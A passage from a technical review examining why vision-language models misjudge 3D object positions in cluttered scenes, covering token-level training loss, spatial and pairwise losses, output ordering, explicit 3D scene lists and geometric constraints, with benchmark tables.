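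Qwen's large gain in counting flat shapes also looks suspicious. With the lines, it was right 45%, 59% and 77% of the time for 12, 16 and 20 objects, but only 13% and 10% for 14 and 18. The picture had four rows, and 12, 16 and 20 are multiples of four. A model that assumed each row had the same number of objects would show this pattern, although Qwen's 41% for 10 objects doesn't fit.

The row numbers matter as much as the lines. In a separate comparison on flat shapes, GPT-4o counted correctly 16.9% of the time on plain pictures, 31.6% with numbered rows and 19.1% with unnumbered rows. Columns and grids didn't really improve counting, and a grid made descriptions worse, but all of these layouts helped visual search by similar amounts. The numbers may help mainly by letting the model keep a running total, which is useful for counting but isn't a form of binding.

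Changing only the prompt's wording does less. On all four tasks that Izadi and colleagues tried, asking GPT-4o to think step by step was less effective than adding the lines. Guo and colleagues likewise found that telling models to count the left half and then the right half, or one shape type after another, didn't help.

No one seems to have tested whether drawn lines improve 3D coordinates. They could reduce swaps, but they add no information about distance. The picture can also be cut into separate images, which raised GPT-4V's accuracy at reading off every object's features from 85% to 100% in Campbell and colleagues' study. When a cropped photograph is used to estimate coordinates, every position will shift unless the image centre in the camera intrinsics is corrected too.

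### Pointing to objects one at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point to objects one at a time, writing each one's image coordinates, shape and colour before answering. They trained a second copy to answer directly. Both copies learned to count objects in pictures with at most 10, then were tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The pointing model still counted well, while the direct model's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts. After training, the pointing model also paid much less attention to look-alikes in visual search.

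This may partly explain why Cheng and colleagues' 3D detector improved so much when it marked each object with a 2D box before giving its 3D position. Writing the 2D location first ties the 3D numbers that follow to one place in the image. Another way to keep each object linked to its position is to give it an ID that points to an entry in a coordinate list.

Pointing has been easiest to teach on artificial pictures, where a program can write out the correct sequence of points. When Haputhanthri and colleagues trained models to count objects in real photographs, the models that pointed still generalized better to larger counts than those that didn't, but both struggled even with counts they had seen in training.

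## Third explanation: the training loss does not measure distance

A VLM learns to write coordinates the same way it learns to write words. At each step of training it reads the picture, the question and the correct answer up to some point, and it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The language-modelling loss for that step is

loss = −ln p(correct token)

and training changes the model so that this number gets smaller. Only the probability of the correct token appears in the formula. It makes no difference which wrong tokens share the rest, so with numbers a near miss can cost as much as a wild one.

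### One wrong digit

If a mug is 2.4 m from the camera and a model that writes one digit per token writes 2.5, one digit is wrong and the mug is 0.1 m out of place. If it writes 9.4, one digit is still wrong, but the mug is 7 m out of place. If the model gave the correct digit a probability of 10% in both cases, the loss on that digit is the same, −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. A wrong sign is also one wrong token, with the same loss at the same probability, but writing −0.40 instead of 0.40 for X moves the mug 0.80 m. Meanwhile, 1.99 m and 2.00 m differ in every digit but are only 1 cm apart.

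In *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this argument to support adding a spatial loss, a training penalty that grows with geometric error. They also point out that the language-modelling loss does not enforce geometric constraints, such as an object's front and right axes being perpendicular.

The argument is right about a single training step, but it is a weaker explanation of the errors people see. The loss is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. Similar pictures tend to have similar distances, so a model trained on enough of them should put most of its probability near the true value, even though no single step rewards it for being close.

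The pattern of errors also fits this explanation poorly. VLMs write 2D boxes as digits too, and the usual loss on those digits is the same, but in *BOP-Refer* the leading models did far better on 2D boxes than on 3D ones. If the loss were the main obstacle, it should have hurt the 2D boxes as well. The comparison is imperfect, because the large labs don't publish their full training recipes and 3D labels are much scarcer than 2D ones. But it suggests that the loss does most harm where the model has little other information to rely on.

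### How a long list goes wrong

The digit example does not depend on the number of objects, so a loss that ignores distance should make the errors as large for one mug as for thirty. If this explanation is to account for errors that rise with object count, the cause has to be that the model writes the objects as a list, each one after the previous ones. During training, the earlier objects in the list are the correct ones, but in use they are the model's own answers, including its mistakes.

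Errors can therefore carry over from one object to the next. If the model places the first object 20% too far away and keeps the others consistent with it, the whole scene ends up too far away. Sahoo, Tibrewal and Gkioxari (2025), in *Aligning Text, Images, and 3D Structure Token-by-Token*, saw a more severe version of this when their model generated pictures instead of coordinates. One wrong token at the start could make the rest of the picture diverge from the intended scene. Coordinates may be less fragile, since the model can use the photograph to correct its errors at every object.

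A model can also list the same object twice, or stop too early. If it has a 2% chance of wrongly ending the list after each object, it will finish a list of 10 objects 83% of the time and a list of 50 only 37% of the time. The language-modelling loss does little to discourage this, because ending a 50-object list after the third object counts as one wrong token, the same as ending it after the 49th.

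The clearest evidence comes from 2D images. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of models on COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and Dense200, a set of very crowded ones. The paper's own model returned about 6 boxes per image on COCO and 88 on Dense200. The table gives F1 scores for drawing boxes and for pointing at objects.

| Model | Boxes, COCO | Boxes, Dense200 | Points, COCO | Points, Dense200 |
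|---|---|---|---|---|
| RynnBrain1.1 | 35.2 | 0.1 | 25.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 46.5 | 14.0 | 65.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.0 | 30.0 | 72.2 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 62.8 | 31.2 | 72.1 | 66.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.8 | 65.0 | 82.2 | 86.6 |
| GroundAnything-VLM | 63.7 | 75.6 | 84.9 | 84.2 |

RynnBrain1.1 did very poorly on the crowded images, with an F1 close to 4% for pointing. A model that pointed correctly at 2 of 88 objects and then stopped would score about the same, with perfect precision and a recall of about 2%. But a model that pointed at many wrong places could also score this low, so we can't tell from the F1 alone whether RynnBrain1.1 stopped early.

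Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.7-Max, by contrast, still point to most of the objects, but their box scores roughly halve, so they seem to have more trouble writing accurate boxes than finding the objects.

GPT-6 Astra and GroundAnything-VLM do no worse on the crowded images than on the other set, except that GroundAnything-VLM's pointing score drops by less than a point. GroundAnything-VLM has only 4 billion parameters and writes its answer one token at a time, so a small model that lists objects sequentially doesn't necessarily fail in a dense scene. However, the two sets contain different images, and these results are all in 2D, where the model doesn't have to estimate distances.

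The format of the list also matters. Yu and colleagues cite an average of 74.5 tokens per box, or more than 5,000 per picture, for an older model, SEED1.5-VL, on Dense200. GroundAnything uses about 5 tokens per box and 447 per picture. A shorter list gives the model fewer chances to make a mistake and is less likely to reach the output limit.

### Overlap, scale and centre terms

The most direct remedy is to give the model a second output whose error a program can measure in space. Liang and colleagues started from a 3D VLM that writes boxes as text between an opening and a closing marker. They attached a regression head to the model's internal activations at the closing marker. It outputs the smallest and largest x, y and z of the box. Two more heads handle orientation and symmetry, and the total loss is

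L = L_LM + λ_box · L_box + λ_ori · L_ori + λ_sym · L_sym

where L_LM is the language-modelling loss and the λ weights rise gradually from the start of training. The box loss has three terms:

L_box = 0.5 · L_overlap + 0.25 · L_scale + 0.25 · L_centre

The overlap term is 1 − GIoU, where GIoU (generalized intersection over union) is the ordinary IoU minus a penalty for empty space. The penalty is the fraction left empty in the smallest box that encloses both the predicted and the true box. Unlike ordinary IoU, GIoU keeps falling as the boxes move apart after they stop overlapping, so training can still pull the predicted box towards a target it misses entirely.

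The scale term takes the difference between the predicted and true sizes along each axis, divides it by the larger of the two, and averages the results over the three axes. A 10 cm prediction for an 8 cm side gives 0.2 for that axis. The centre term is the distance between the predicted and true centres divided by the diagonal of the true box, capped at 1.

The formulas give these values for boxes of the right size and orientation that slip along one edge, which makes the scale term zero.

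| True object | Slip | Overlap term | Centre term | Box loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm cube | 5 cm | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 8 cm cube | 20 cm | 1.43 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 8 cm cube | 2 m | 1.92 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 80 cm cube | 20 cm | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

This loss grows with geometric error, but mostly over short distances. For a mug-sized object, the centre term reaches its maximum at an error of 14 cm and stays there, and increasing the error from 20 cm to 2 m adds only 0.25 to the total loss. GPT-6 Astra's median distance error in *BOP-Refer* was slightly larger than 14 cm, so for a model like it the centre term would often be at its maximum. The loss also measures error relative to the object's size, so a 20 cm error counts four times as much for the mug as for the armchair.

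The orientation loss gives weight 0.8 to an alignment term, based on one minus the cosine of the angle between each predicted axis and the true one, and weight 0.2 to a term that penalizes axes that aren't perpendicular. As the alignment error shrinks, the program raises it to a smaller power (1, then 1/2, then 1/4) to keep the penalty steep near zero. The symmetry loss compares the predicted and true lists of symmetric axes in a similar way.

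These spatial loss terms all act on the heads, but the digits that the model writes come from its ordinary text output. The terms can therefore improve the digits only indirectly, by changing the layers that the heads and the text output share.

Liang and colleagues trained three versions: one on their data alone, one with special tokens for plus and minus signs and for symmetry, and one that also had the spatial losses. The table shows the percentage of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.25.

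| Benchmark | Data only | With special tokens | With spatial losses too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanRefer (room scans) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Multi3DRefer (room scans) | 55.4 | 57.4 | 60.1 |
| RefCOCO (photographs) | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.7 |
| RefCOCO+ (photographs) | 68.9 | 69.3 | 70.3 |
| RefCOCOg (photographs) | 62.4 | 62.4 | 63.4 |

The losses added about 2.5 points on room scans and about 1 point on single photographs. The sign tokens added about as much on the room scans, as one would expect if a single wrong sign can move an object across the room. The "true" boxes for the photographs are estimates from reconstruction programs, so small gains on them are hard to interpret.

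Another experiment in the same paper contradicts one of these gains. When Liang and colleagues tested depth input on RefCOCO+, the version with spatial losses scored 67.8 with depth and the version with data alone scored 68.7. They also tripled the weight of tokens inside boxes in the language-modelling loss after the first 2,000 training steps, and they don't separate the effect of this change from that of the spatial losses.

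The depth experiment better shows the limits of a spatial loss. Without depth input, the share of correct boxes on RefCOCO+ fell to 1.2% for the version with data alone and 2.5% for the version with spatial losses. Some of that drop may come from removing an input the model had learned to rely on. Even so, a loss that measures distance barely helped a model that had lost its source of distance information.

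### Losses on pairs of points

Other systems supervise the distances between things instead of the position of each one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial 3D-LLM*, start from a point cloud, a set of measured 3D points, and not from a photograph. Their program condenses the scene into 256 reference points, and a small network shifts each one towards the centre of the nearest object. Two losses guide the shifts. The centre loss is the average distance between each reference point and its target. The pairwise loss is

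L_pair = (1/N) · Σ | d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ |

where d̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted distance between points i and j, dᵢⱼ is the true one, and N is the number of pairs. The total adds both to the language-modelling loss, with weights that the paper doesn't give.

These losses improve the scene description that the language model reads, but the coordinates it writes still depend on the ordinary loss. Wang and colleagues tested their design by removing whole modules. Adding the last module, which contains the layer that shifts the points, raised the F1 score on Multi3DRefer from 43.4 to 48.3. That module also added several attention layers, so the test does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from the pairwise loss.

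Su, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *DK-VLM*, isolate their spatial loss more cleanly. Their system estimates a 3D point for each visual token with a separate reconstruction model, and uses these points to control how strongly the tokens influence one another. During training, a small head also looks at 256 pairs of visual tokens per example and predicts the distance and direction from one point to the other. The loss for a pair is

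L_pair = Huber( ŷ − ln(1 + d) ) + 0.5 · (1 − cos θ)

where d is the distance between the two estimated points, ŷ is the head's prediction of ln(1 + d), and θ is the angle between the predicted and target directions. The Huber function squares small errors and grows only linearly for large ones, which limits the influence of outliers. Because of the logarithm, an error of 0.1 in a distance of 0.5 costs about ten times as much as the same error in a distance of 4. The weight of this loss rises to 0.1 over the first 5% of training, and the head plays no part when the model answers questions.

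The full system scored 74.33 on VSI-Bench, against 73.20 without the pairwise loss. When Su and colleagues trained on a tenth of the data, the loss added only 0.27 points. Removing the geometric transforms from the attention layers lowered the score by 4.31 points, so the loss helped much less than the extra geometric input. No VSI-Bench question requires coordinates as an answer, so these results are indirect evidence about position errors.

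Su and colleagues also centre and rescale the estimated points in each video before the model uses them. The distances in the loss appear to come from these rescaled points. If so, the model can learn proportions from the loss but not distances in metres.

### What a pairwise loss leaves undetermined

Take the mug and the bowl from the scoring example, which are 0.80 m apart at a depth of 2 m. If a model places both of them 1 m too far away, they are still 0.80 m apart and the pairwise distance loss is zero. The same holds for any shift t and any rotation or reflection R of the whole layout, because

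‖(R·pᵢ + t) − (R·pⱼ + t)‖ = ‖pᵢ − pⱼ‖

A pairwise distance loss alone can't teach a model where the scene is. With two objects, the loss stays the same if the model swaps their names. Adding the direction between the points to the loss, as Su and colleagues do, penalizes rotated and mirrored layouts but not shifted ones.

| Change to the whole layout | Pairwise distance | Pairwise distance and direction | Centre position |
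|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | no penalty | no penalty | penalty |
| Turned or mirrored | no penalty | penalty | penalty |
| Enlarged | penalty | penalty | penalty |

This matters because the strongest models mostly misjudge distance from the camera. If a model's depth estimates are 10% too large, the mug and the bowl are each 20 cm out of place, but the distance between them is only 8 cm too long. For objects close together on a table, the pairwise loss would reflect even less of the error. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by also using the centre loss.

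The number of pairs also grows much faster than the number of objects. With n objects there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for 10 objects and 1,225 for 50. At the same average error, a loss that sums over all pairs would be about 27 times as large in the larger scene, and could outweigh the language-modelling loss. Averaging over the pairs, as Wang and colleagues do, has the opposite drawback. If one object is 20 cm out of place and the rest are correct, the average rises by at most 4 cm in the scene of 10 and 0.8 cm in the scene of 50. A single large error, the kind that a mix-up between objects produces, therefore barely changes the average in a dense scene.

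Su and colleagues keep the number of pairs fixed at 256, but these are pairs of visual tokens, not objects. If each picture has 1,024 tokens and a mug covers one of them, uniform sampling would include the mug in about one pair for every two pictures. Most pairs would come from the table, the walls and other large surfaces.

None of the three systems' papers seems to report its gains by the number of objects in the scene. Liang and colleagues come closest. Their spatial losses helped about equally on ScanRefer, where each phrase refers to one object, and on Multi3DRefer, where a phrase can refer to several. But that comparison is about how many objects a phrase refers to, not how many are in the scene, so whether spatial losses help in dense scenes remains untested.

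### Heavier weights and single-token numbers

A simpler option keeps the language-modelling loss but gives more weight to the tokens that spell out numbers. Yadav, Liu and Qi (2025), in *Exploring Primitive Visual Measurement Understanding and the Role of Output Format*, did this while training VLMs to list flat shapes with their colours, rotations and centre coordinates. They report that the extra weight improved numerical estimates. The weighting makes errors on numbers count for more than errors on words, but it doesn't penalise 2.5 less than 9.4. Tripling the weight raises the loss in the digit example from 2.3 to 6.9 for both answers.

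Accuracy did fall in their tests when the number of shapes went up. The training pictures had 2 to 4 shapes. When MiniCPM-V 2.6 answered in sentences, it got 68.8% of the attributes right on new pictures of the same kind and 54.1% on pictures with 5 or 6 shapes in unfamiliar layouts. The layouts changed too, so the drop can't be attributed to the number of shapes alone. The answer format made a smaller difference, with the model scoring 51.7% on the pictures with 5 or 6 shapes when it answered in a bracketed, code-like format.

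Another approach is to give each coordinate its own token. Sahoo and colleagues divide each coordinate's range into equal bins and add one token per bin to the vocabulary of their model, Kyvo. These tokens cut the average description of a scene from 271 tokens to 93. They trained Kyvo on 120,000 computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple shapes each, and scored it by the share of objects it got right, counting missed and invented objects as errors.

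| Bin width | Score for reading a scene from a picture |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 0.005 | 0.57 |

Wide bins lose precision. With a width of 0.5, rounding alone can put an object off by 0.25 along each axis, and the scoring tolerances run from 0.05 to 0.25, so even a perfect model would fail many matches. Narrow bins get too few training examples. A range of 6 units has 120 bins at a width of 0.05 and 1,200 at a width of 0.005, so each bin gets, on average, a tenth as many examples.

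Single-token numbers don't remove the basic flaw either. The bins for 2.40 and 2.45 are separate tokens, and the loss treats them as no more alike than the bins for 2.40 and 9.40. Sahoo and colleagues therefore also added a set of sine and cosine values to the learned vector for each bin, which gives neighbouring numbers similar vectors. With plenty of training data, this made no difference. With little data, the combination still worked, while performance collapsed with either learned vectors or sine and cosine values alone. Models thus seem able to learn numerical order from enough examples, and designers seem able to build it in when examples are scarce.

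On Objectron, which has real photographs of everyday objects, Kyvo scored 0.48 and the best version of Cube R-CNN, a specialist 3D detector, scored 0.40. On ARKitScenes, which has real photographs of cluttered rooms, Kyvo scored 0.21 and Cube R-CNN scored 0.22. Kyvo's lead disappeared in the denser scenes, but the noisier labels in ARKitScenes may also have contributed.

Yu and colleagues found that coordinate tokens also helped in 2D. Replacing ordinary digits with 1,000 coordinate tokens raised the average score by 1.4 points for the version that generates one token at a time and by 5.7 points for a version that generates several at once.

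### The order of the list

If the correct answer lists the objects in random order, a model can't know which one comes next. With 10 objects in view, the loss on the first entry can't fall below ln 10, or 2.3, on average, however well the model reads the scene. With 50 objects, the minimum is 3.9. A fixed order removes this penalty and also determines which objects the model can use as context for the others.

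*On the Feasibility and Opportunity of Autoregressive 3D Object Detection* (Huang, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with AutoReg3D, a detector for driving scenes that is not a VLM. AutoReg3D reads laser scans, which measure distance directly, and writes each object as ten tokens, with 5 cm bins for position and size.

| Order of objects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
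| Random | 68.9 | 49.9 | 56.3 |
| Most laser points first | 72.8 | 55.2 | 61.8 |
| Nearest first | 74.9 | 59.4 | 65.8 |

The order alone changed F1 by 9.5 points, far more than any spatial loss described above. Huang and colleagues explain that near objects hide far ones, so it helps to locate the near ones first. A VLM with only a photograph might gain less, because it would have to judge which object is nearest before starting the list, and it is worst at judging distance. A left-to-right order would be easier to follow.

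AutoReg3D is also the best evidence against the third explanation. In this test it trained only on the ordinary token loss, which ignores distance. CenterPoint, a standard detector that trains on geometric error, reached the same F1 of 65.8 with the same type of encoder. With two newer encoders, AutoReg3D scored about 2 points lower than competing models. The distance thresholds in nuScenes are so loose that the comparison would not show differences of a few centimetres. But the nuScenes street scenes are crowded, and in them a model that writes positions as tokens can match one that learns from distances if it has good depth data.

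AutoReg3D's weak point was recall, as it missed slightly more objects than the best rival with each of the four encoders. Repetition was less of a problem, since its extra boxes rarely overlapped boxes it had already written. Huang and colleagues recovered some of the missed objects by passing the finished list to a second copy of the model, trained on random order, which could add objects anywhere. This raised recall from 59.4 to 60.2.

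### Writing in parallel and scoring the whole list

If writing one object after another causes the errors, a model could write several at once. The parallel version of GroundAnything starts with a block of 32 blank tokens and fills them in over a few passes, and each token can use all the others in the block. At about 5 tokens per box, a block holds roughly six boxes, and the model still writes the blocks one after another.

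The parallel version was about 2.6 times as fast on COCO, but it was less accurate on crowded pictures. It scored 70.0 on Dense200, against 75.6 for the one-by-one version, and 33.8 against 40.7 on VisDrone, a set of aerial pictures full of tiny objects. It was better at finding a single described object, scoring 91.1 against 83.6 on RefCOCOg. These results don't support the idea that sequential writing makes dense scenes hard, but they don't rule it out, because the parallel version had to learn a second way of writing and still wrote its blocks in order.

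Reinforcement learning addresses both the training loss and the lists that end too early. The model writes several complete answers for the same scene, a program scores each one against the true boxes, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. The score depends on how much the model's boxes overlap the true ones, so writing 9.4 scores lower than writing 2.5 if 2.5 is close enough to the true value to leave some overlap. A list that stops after 3 of 50 objects also scores far lower than one that stops after 49. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned AutoReg3D with such a reward. F1 rose from 65.8 to 66.7, and recall rose by 1.5 points while precision fell by 0.4. Yu and colleagues based 70% of their box reward on finding the complete set of objects and 30% on placing them precisely.

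## Fourth explanation: the model has no explicit 3D map

Strong language models calculate well from a written list of objects and coordinates. On this explanation, VLMs misplace objects because they have no such list and must work out the geometry from visual tokens every time they answer. The remedy is to have specialised programs measure the scene and give the model the results as text, a map or functions it can call.

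The best evidence comes from *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning* (Kocour, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 800 questions from VSI-Bench, a benchmark of room videos. The model scored 68.6% when it had 32 frames from each video, and 94.8% when it also had a text list of each annotated object's name, true centre and true size.

The lack of a map could also explain why models have trouble with crowded scenes. Fifty objects have 1,225 distances between them, and if a model uses the picture to estimate each distance separately, the estimates can easily contradict each other. A map of the objects' positions needs only 150 numbers, three coordinates per object, and these determine all the distances.

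### From pictures to a list

Outside an experiment, a program has to produce the list from images. Kocour and colleagues do this with published models, without retraining them. First, a reconstruction model called Pi3X takes up to 106 video frames and estimates a 3D point in metres for each pixel, along with the camera's position in each frame. The program discards low-confidence points and points where the depth changes by more than 3% between neighbouring pixels. It then rotates the scene so that the floor lies flat at height zero.

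Next, a segmentation model called SAM 3 outlines every object that matches a name on a list. The list has 157 common indoor objects, plus the 60 names that appear most often in automatic captions of the frames. Each outline selects a set of 3D points. The same chair can appear in many frames, so the program has to group the sets that belong to the same object. It divides space into 5 cm cells and links two sets from different frames if their centres are at most 1.5 m apart and they share at least 25% of the cells that the smaller set fills. It does not merge two outlines that have the same name in one frame, since they are probably different objects, such as two chairs side by side.

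Finally, the program fits a box to each object's points and writes the object's name and the box's centre and side lengths as text. The whole process takes about three minutes per video on one graphics processor, and the same list is used for every question about the room.

Yuan, Kumar and Wang (2026), in *Boosting MLLM Spatial Reasoning with Geometrically Referenced 3D Scene Representations*, add a step that ties the list to the pictures. They give each object a number, its ID, and write that ID on the image at the object's centre. If R is the camera's rotation and t its shift, an object centre C in room coordinates becomes

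(x, y, z) = R·C + t

in camera coordinates, and the pinhole relation gives the pixel. If the depth map shows a nearer surface at that pixel, another object is in the way and the program leaves the ID out. This check needs some tolerance, because the centre of a solid object always lies a little behind its own visible surface.

In one of their examples, GPT-5 uses the list to work out whether a coffee machine is on the left or the right of someone sitting in a red chair and facing the bed. It finds the chair at (290, −325) and the bed at (65, −285), in centimetres. The coffee machine has no entry, so GPT-5 estimates its position from the cabinet underneath it, at about (40, −45). From the chair, the direction to the bed is (−225, 40) and the direction to the coffee machine is (−250, 280). Their cross product is −53,000, and the negative sign means the coffee machine is on the right, which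 is correct. Without the list, GPT-5 answered left.

With the list and the IDs, GPT-5's score on VSI-Bench rose from 50.3 to 58.7. When Yuan and colleagues removed only the IDs from the images, the score fell back to 50.3. This drop is limited evidence for IDs, because their list deliberately omits the objects' names. Without the IDs, GPT-5 had a set of boxes and no direct way to tell which was the bed. Kocour and colleagues' list has names and no IDs, and it helps too. IDs should matter most when several objects share a name, as with five mugs on one table, but neither team tested that case.

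### Measurements or a map?

The table gives the scores of seven models on the 800 questions. "Measured list" is the one that the program built from the frames.

| Model | Frames only | Frames and measured list | Frames and true list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 53.6 | 61.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4 | 69.6 | 91.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.6 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5 | 51.2 | 61.4 | 87.9 |
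| GPT-6 Astra | 65.0 | 74.7 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.4 | 51.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 63.2 | 61.8 | 70.7 |

The true list comes from the same annotations that produced the benchmark's answers, so the last column is an upper limit. The two open-weight Qwen models benefited much less from the list. Qwen3-VL-32B had to answer immediately in at most 64 tokens, which leaves little room for arithmetic, but the 8B model reasoned first and still reached only 68.2%. The claim that language models calculate well from a list therefore holds for the strongest models but less so for small ones.

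The measured list gave a much smaller gain than the true one. On the full benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score for distances between objects rose from 52.2 to 69.7, but its score for object sizes fell from 76.5 to 69.1. The size score fell because some boxes covered only the part of a large object that the program had reconstructed, and the model output the size of the box.

A measured list gives the model accurate distances and makes them explicit, so either could explain the gain. To separate the two, Kocour and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to write its own list from the frames, in the same format, before it saw any questions. It listed about 120 objects per scene. With its own list, it scored no better than with the video alone, and 10.5 points lower than with the measured list. Asking Gemini 3.8 Flash to draw a rough map of the room before answering didn't change its score either.

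This is a serious problem for the fourth explanation. If the models lacked only an explicit map, writing one should have helped. They seem to lack the measurements that go into the map, which is the first explanation.

Some evidence does suggest that an explicit map can help. *Have I Scene This Before? (2026)* describes an assistant that remembers where it has seen objects through a wearable camera. Giving rival systems the exact measurements each question needed improved their answers to geometric questions but hardly helped with counterfactual ones, which ask about a situation that differs from the real one. The paper concludes that those systems lacked a consistent representation in which to combine what they had seen. Removing the spatial detail from the assistant's own memory lowered its accuracy from 51.5% to 34.9%. A shared map may therefore matter in its own right when a model has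 to combine many views, but a model given a single photograph doesn't have to do that.

### Errors planted in a correct list

Kocour and colleagues also used the true lists to find out which mistakes matter. They changed one thing at a time and measured how much accuracy the model lost compared with the intact list. They still gave the model the 32 frames and warned in the prompt that the list could contain errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 590 questions that name specific objects, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered up to 1,165 in a larger study. The table shows the points lost.

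| Change to the true list | 3.8 Flash, all questions | 3.8 Flash, numerical | 3.8 Flash, multiple choice | 3.5 Flash-Lite, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in question removed | 17.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 | 29.8 |
| Object in question duplicated | 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.1 | 10.9 |
| Object in question doubled in size | 23.9 | 45.7 | 2.1 | 23.0 |
| Object in question shifted 0.5 m | 7.6 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
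| Object in question shifted 1 m | 14.5 | 18.6 | 10.4 | 10.7 |
| 50% more objects, all unrelated | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| Half of the other objects removed | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.3 |
| No list at all | 26.2 | 36.4 | 15.9 | 32.2 |

The two rows about the rest of the scene are the most relevant to crowding. The unrelated objects belonged to categories found in neither the room nor the question, and the program put them in free spots on the floor. Flash-Lite's accuracy barely changed between a list with half of the other objects removed and one with 50% more objects, which is about three times as long. When the coordinates are correct, a longer list barely reduces accuracy.

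This result is limited because the extra objects were in the list but not in the pictures, so they didn't make the pictures harder to interpret. They also had different names from the objects in the question, so they added clutter but no look-alikes. The closest thing to a look-alike was the duplicate, a second entry with the same name 62 cm from the first. It lowered scores by 11.6 points on numerical questions, which include counting, and had almost no effect on multiple choice.

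An object missing from the list matters only if the question is about that object. Removing 20% of all objects at random lowered Flash-Lite's score by 12.9 points, and removing 50% lowered it by 27.2. Removing half of the objects that the question didn't name had almost no effect.

Moving the object by 10 cm had no measurable effect on Flash-Lite, and moving it by 25 cm lowered its score by 1.6 points. The effects were small because the questions are about distances and directions across a room. If a robot used the list to reach for a mug, a 25 cm error in the mug's position would put its grasp off by 25 cm.

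The models also tended to copy mistakes. When an error in the list pointed towards a particular wrong answer, such as a doubled box on a question about size, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave an answer in that direction 66.4% of the time, compared with 21.5% from the video alone. Flash-Lite scored about 6 points lower with the list of a different room than with no list. A VLM that reports coordinates from a list will therefore mostly be as accurate as the list, and whether its errors rise with the number of objects depends on the programs that built the list.

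### Tools also miss and merge objects

Programs that build an explicit 3D map also have trouble with clutter. Across 31 rooms, the system from Kocour and colleagues listed 68% of the annotated objects. At that rate, its list for a table of 30 objects would miss about ten. It listed every object named in the question for only 31% of questions. A rival system, ConceptGraphs, found 40% of the objects and listed every named object for 5% of questions.

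The researchers then used the annotations to repair an earlier version of their list, which scored 24.1 points below the true list. Fixing five kinds of error together recovered 13.4 points. The gain shrank by 8.5 points when they left out the repair of missed objects, but leaving out any one of the other repairs (duplicates, wrong names, inaccurate boxes or background objects) made no significant difference.

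The other failure is in merging detections of the same object. In *SpaceMCP*, Izhac, Yoshida and Clark (2026) built a system that reconstructs a room from video and lets a VLM query the result. It does very well on distances but scored 46.2 on VSI-Bench's counting questions, against 82.1 for a 7-billion-parameter VLM trained on spatial tasks. The system merges detections from different frames if their points come within 0.5 m of each other, unless the two objects ever appear together in one frame. Two mugs 10 cm apart that never share a frame therefore become one mug, while a long sofa seen from both ends can become two. If the segmentation is wrong, the resulting box still looks normal, and the error passes into every later calculation.

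Yuan and colleagues group neighbouring cells that have the same label, so two chairs that touch can be merged into one. They acknowledge that this works poorly in cluttered scenes and makes counts and sizes less accurate. SAM 3 also has trouble with descriptions. It finds chairs reliably, but for "the chair by the door" it returns either every chair or none, so the VLM has to choose among similar chairs itself.

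Some of these failures come from matching objects across video frames and would not occur with a single photograph. The rest depend on how closely the objects are packed. Fifty objects spread through a hall may cause fewer mergers than ten in a drawer. None of these papers reports how many objects its tools miss as the object count rises, so the objection is plausible but nobody has measured its size.

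### Rules that positions must obey

A program can also check or correct positions with geometric constraints, rules that any real scene obeys. The simplest is that each position must project onto the pixel where the object appears. Every point on the line of sight meets this constraint, so (0.60, 0.15, 3.00) would fit the mug as well as (0.40, 0.10, 2.00). The constraint therefore does not determine any object's depth. It is much better at catching mix-ups between objects. If the model gives the mug the position of a bowl 80 cm to its left at the same depth, the point lands 400 pixels from the mug.

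Another rule is that solid objects can't overlap in space. This only helps where one object partly hides another in the picture, because the nearer object must then be far enough in front to avoid a collision. Objects whose outlines are separate in the picture lie on different lines of sight, so they can't collide at any depth. Partial hiding is more common in dense scenes.

Support by a surface is more powerful. Suppose that the camera points horizontally and the tabletop is a height h below it. An object standing on the table must then satisfy

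Z = f · h / (v_b − cy)

where v_b is the pixel row of the object's base. With f = 1,000, a table 15 cm below the camera and a base 75 pixels below the image centre, the depth is 2 m. Misreading the base by 5 pixels gives 2.14 m. From 50 cm above the table, the same slip would cost about 4 cm.

All the objects on the table share the same h, so the rule replaces 50 unknown depths with one unknown height. But the rule depends on seeing where each object meets the table, and the objects in front tend to hide that part.

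*Spatial-Zero (2026)* defines the support rule for boxes by the share of the upper object's footprint that lies over the support and the vertical gap between the two. Its rules count a tabletop object as left of another only if they are at least 10.5 cm apart in that direction, and otherwise treat the case as ambiguous. When 30 objects are scattered over a square metre, the nearest neighbour is on average about 9 cm away, so rules with such margins can't determine the order of many neighbours.

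| Rule | Errors it can catch | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the image | swapped objects, wrong direction | the depth of every object |
| No overlap | collisions where one object hides another | the depth of objects that are separate in the picture |
| Support by a surface | floating or sunken objects | the camera's height above the surface |

All three rules together still don't determine the overall scale, because they also hold if the whole scene is 20% larger. They can reduce many unknown depths to one, but finding that one requires a known size, a measured distance or a second camera. *UniMetric* finds one scale that suits several familiar objects, so its method would fit well at this step.

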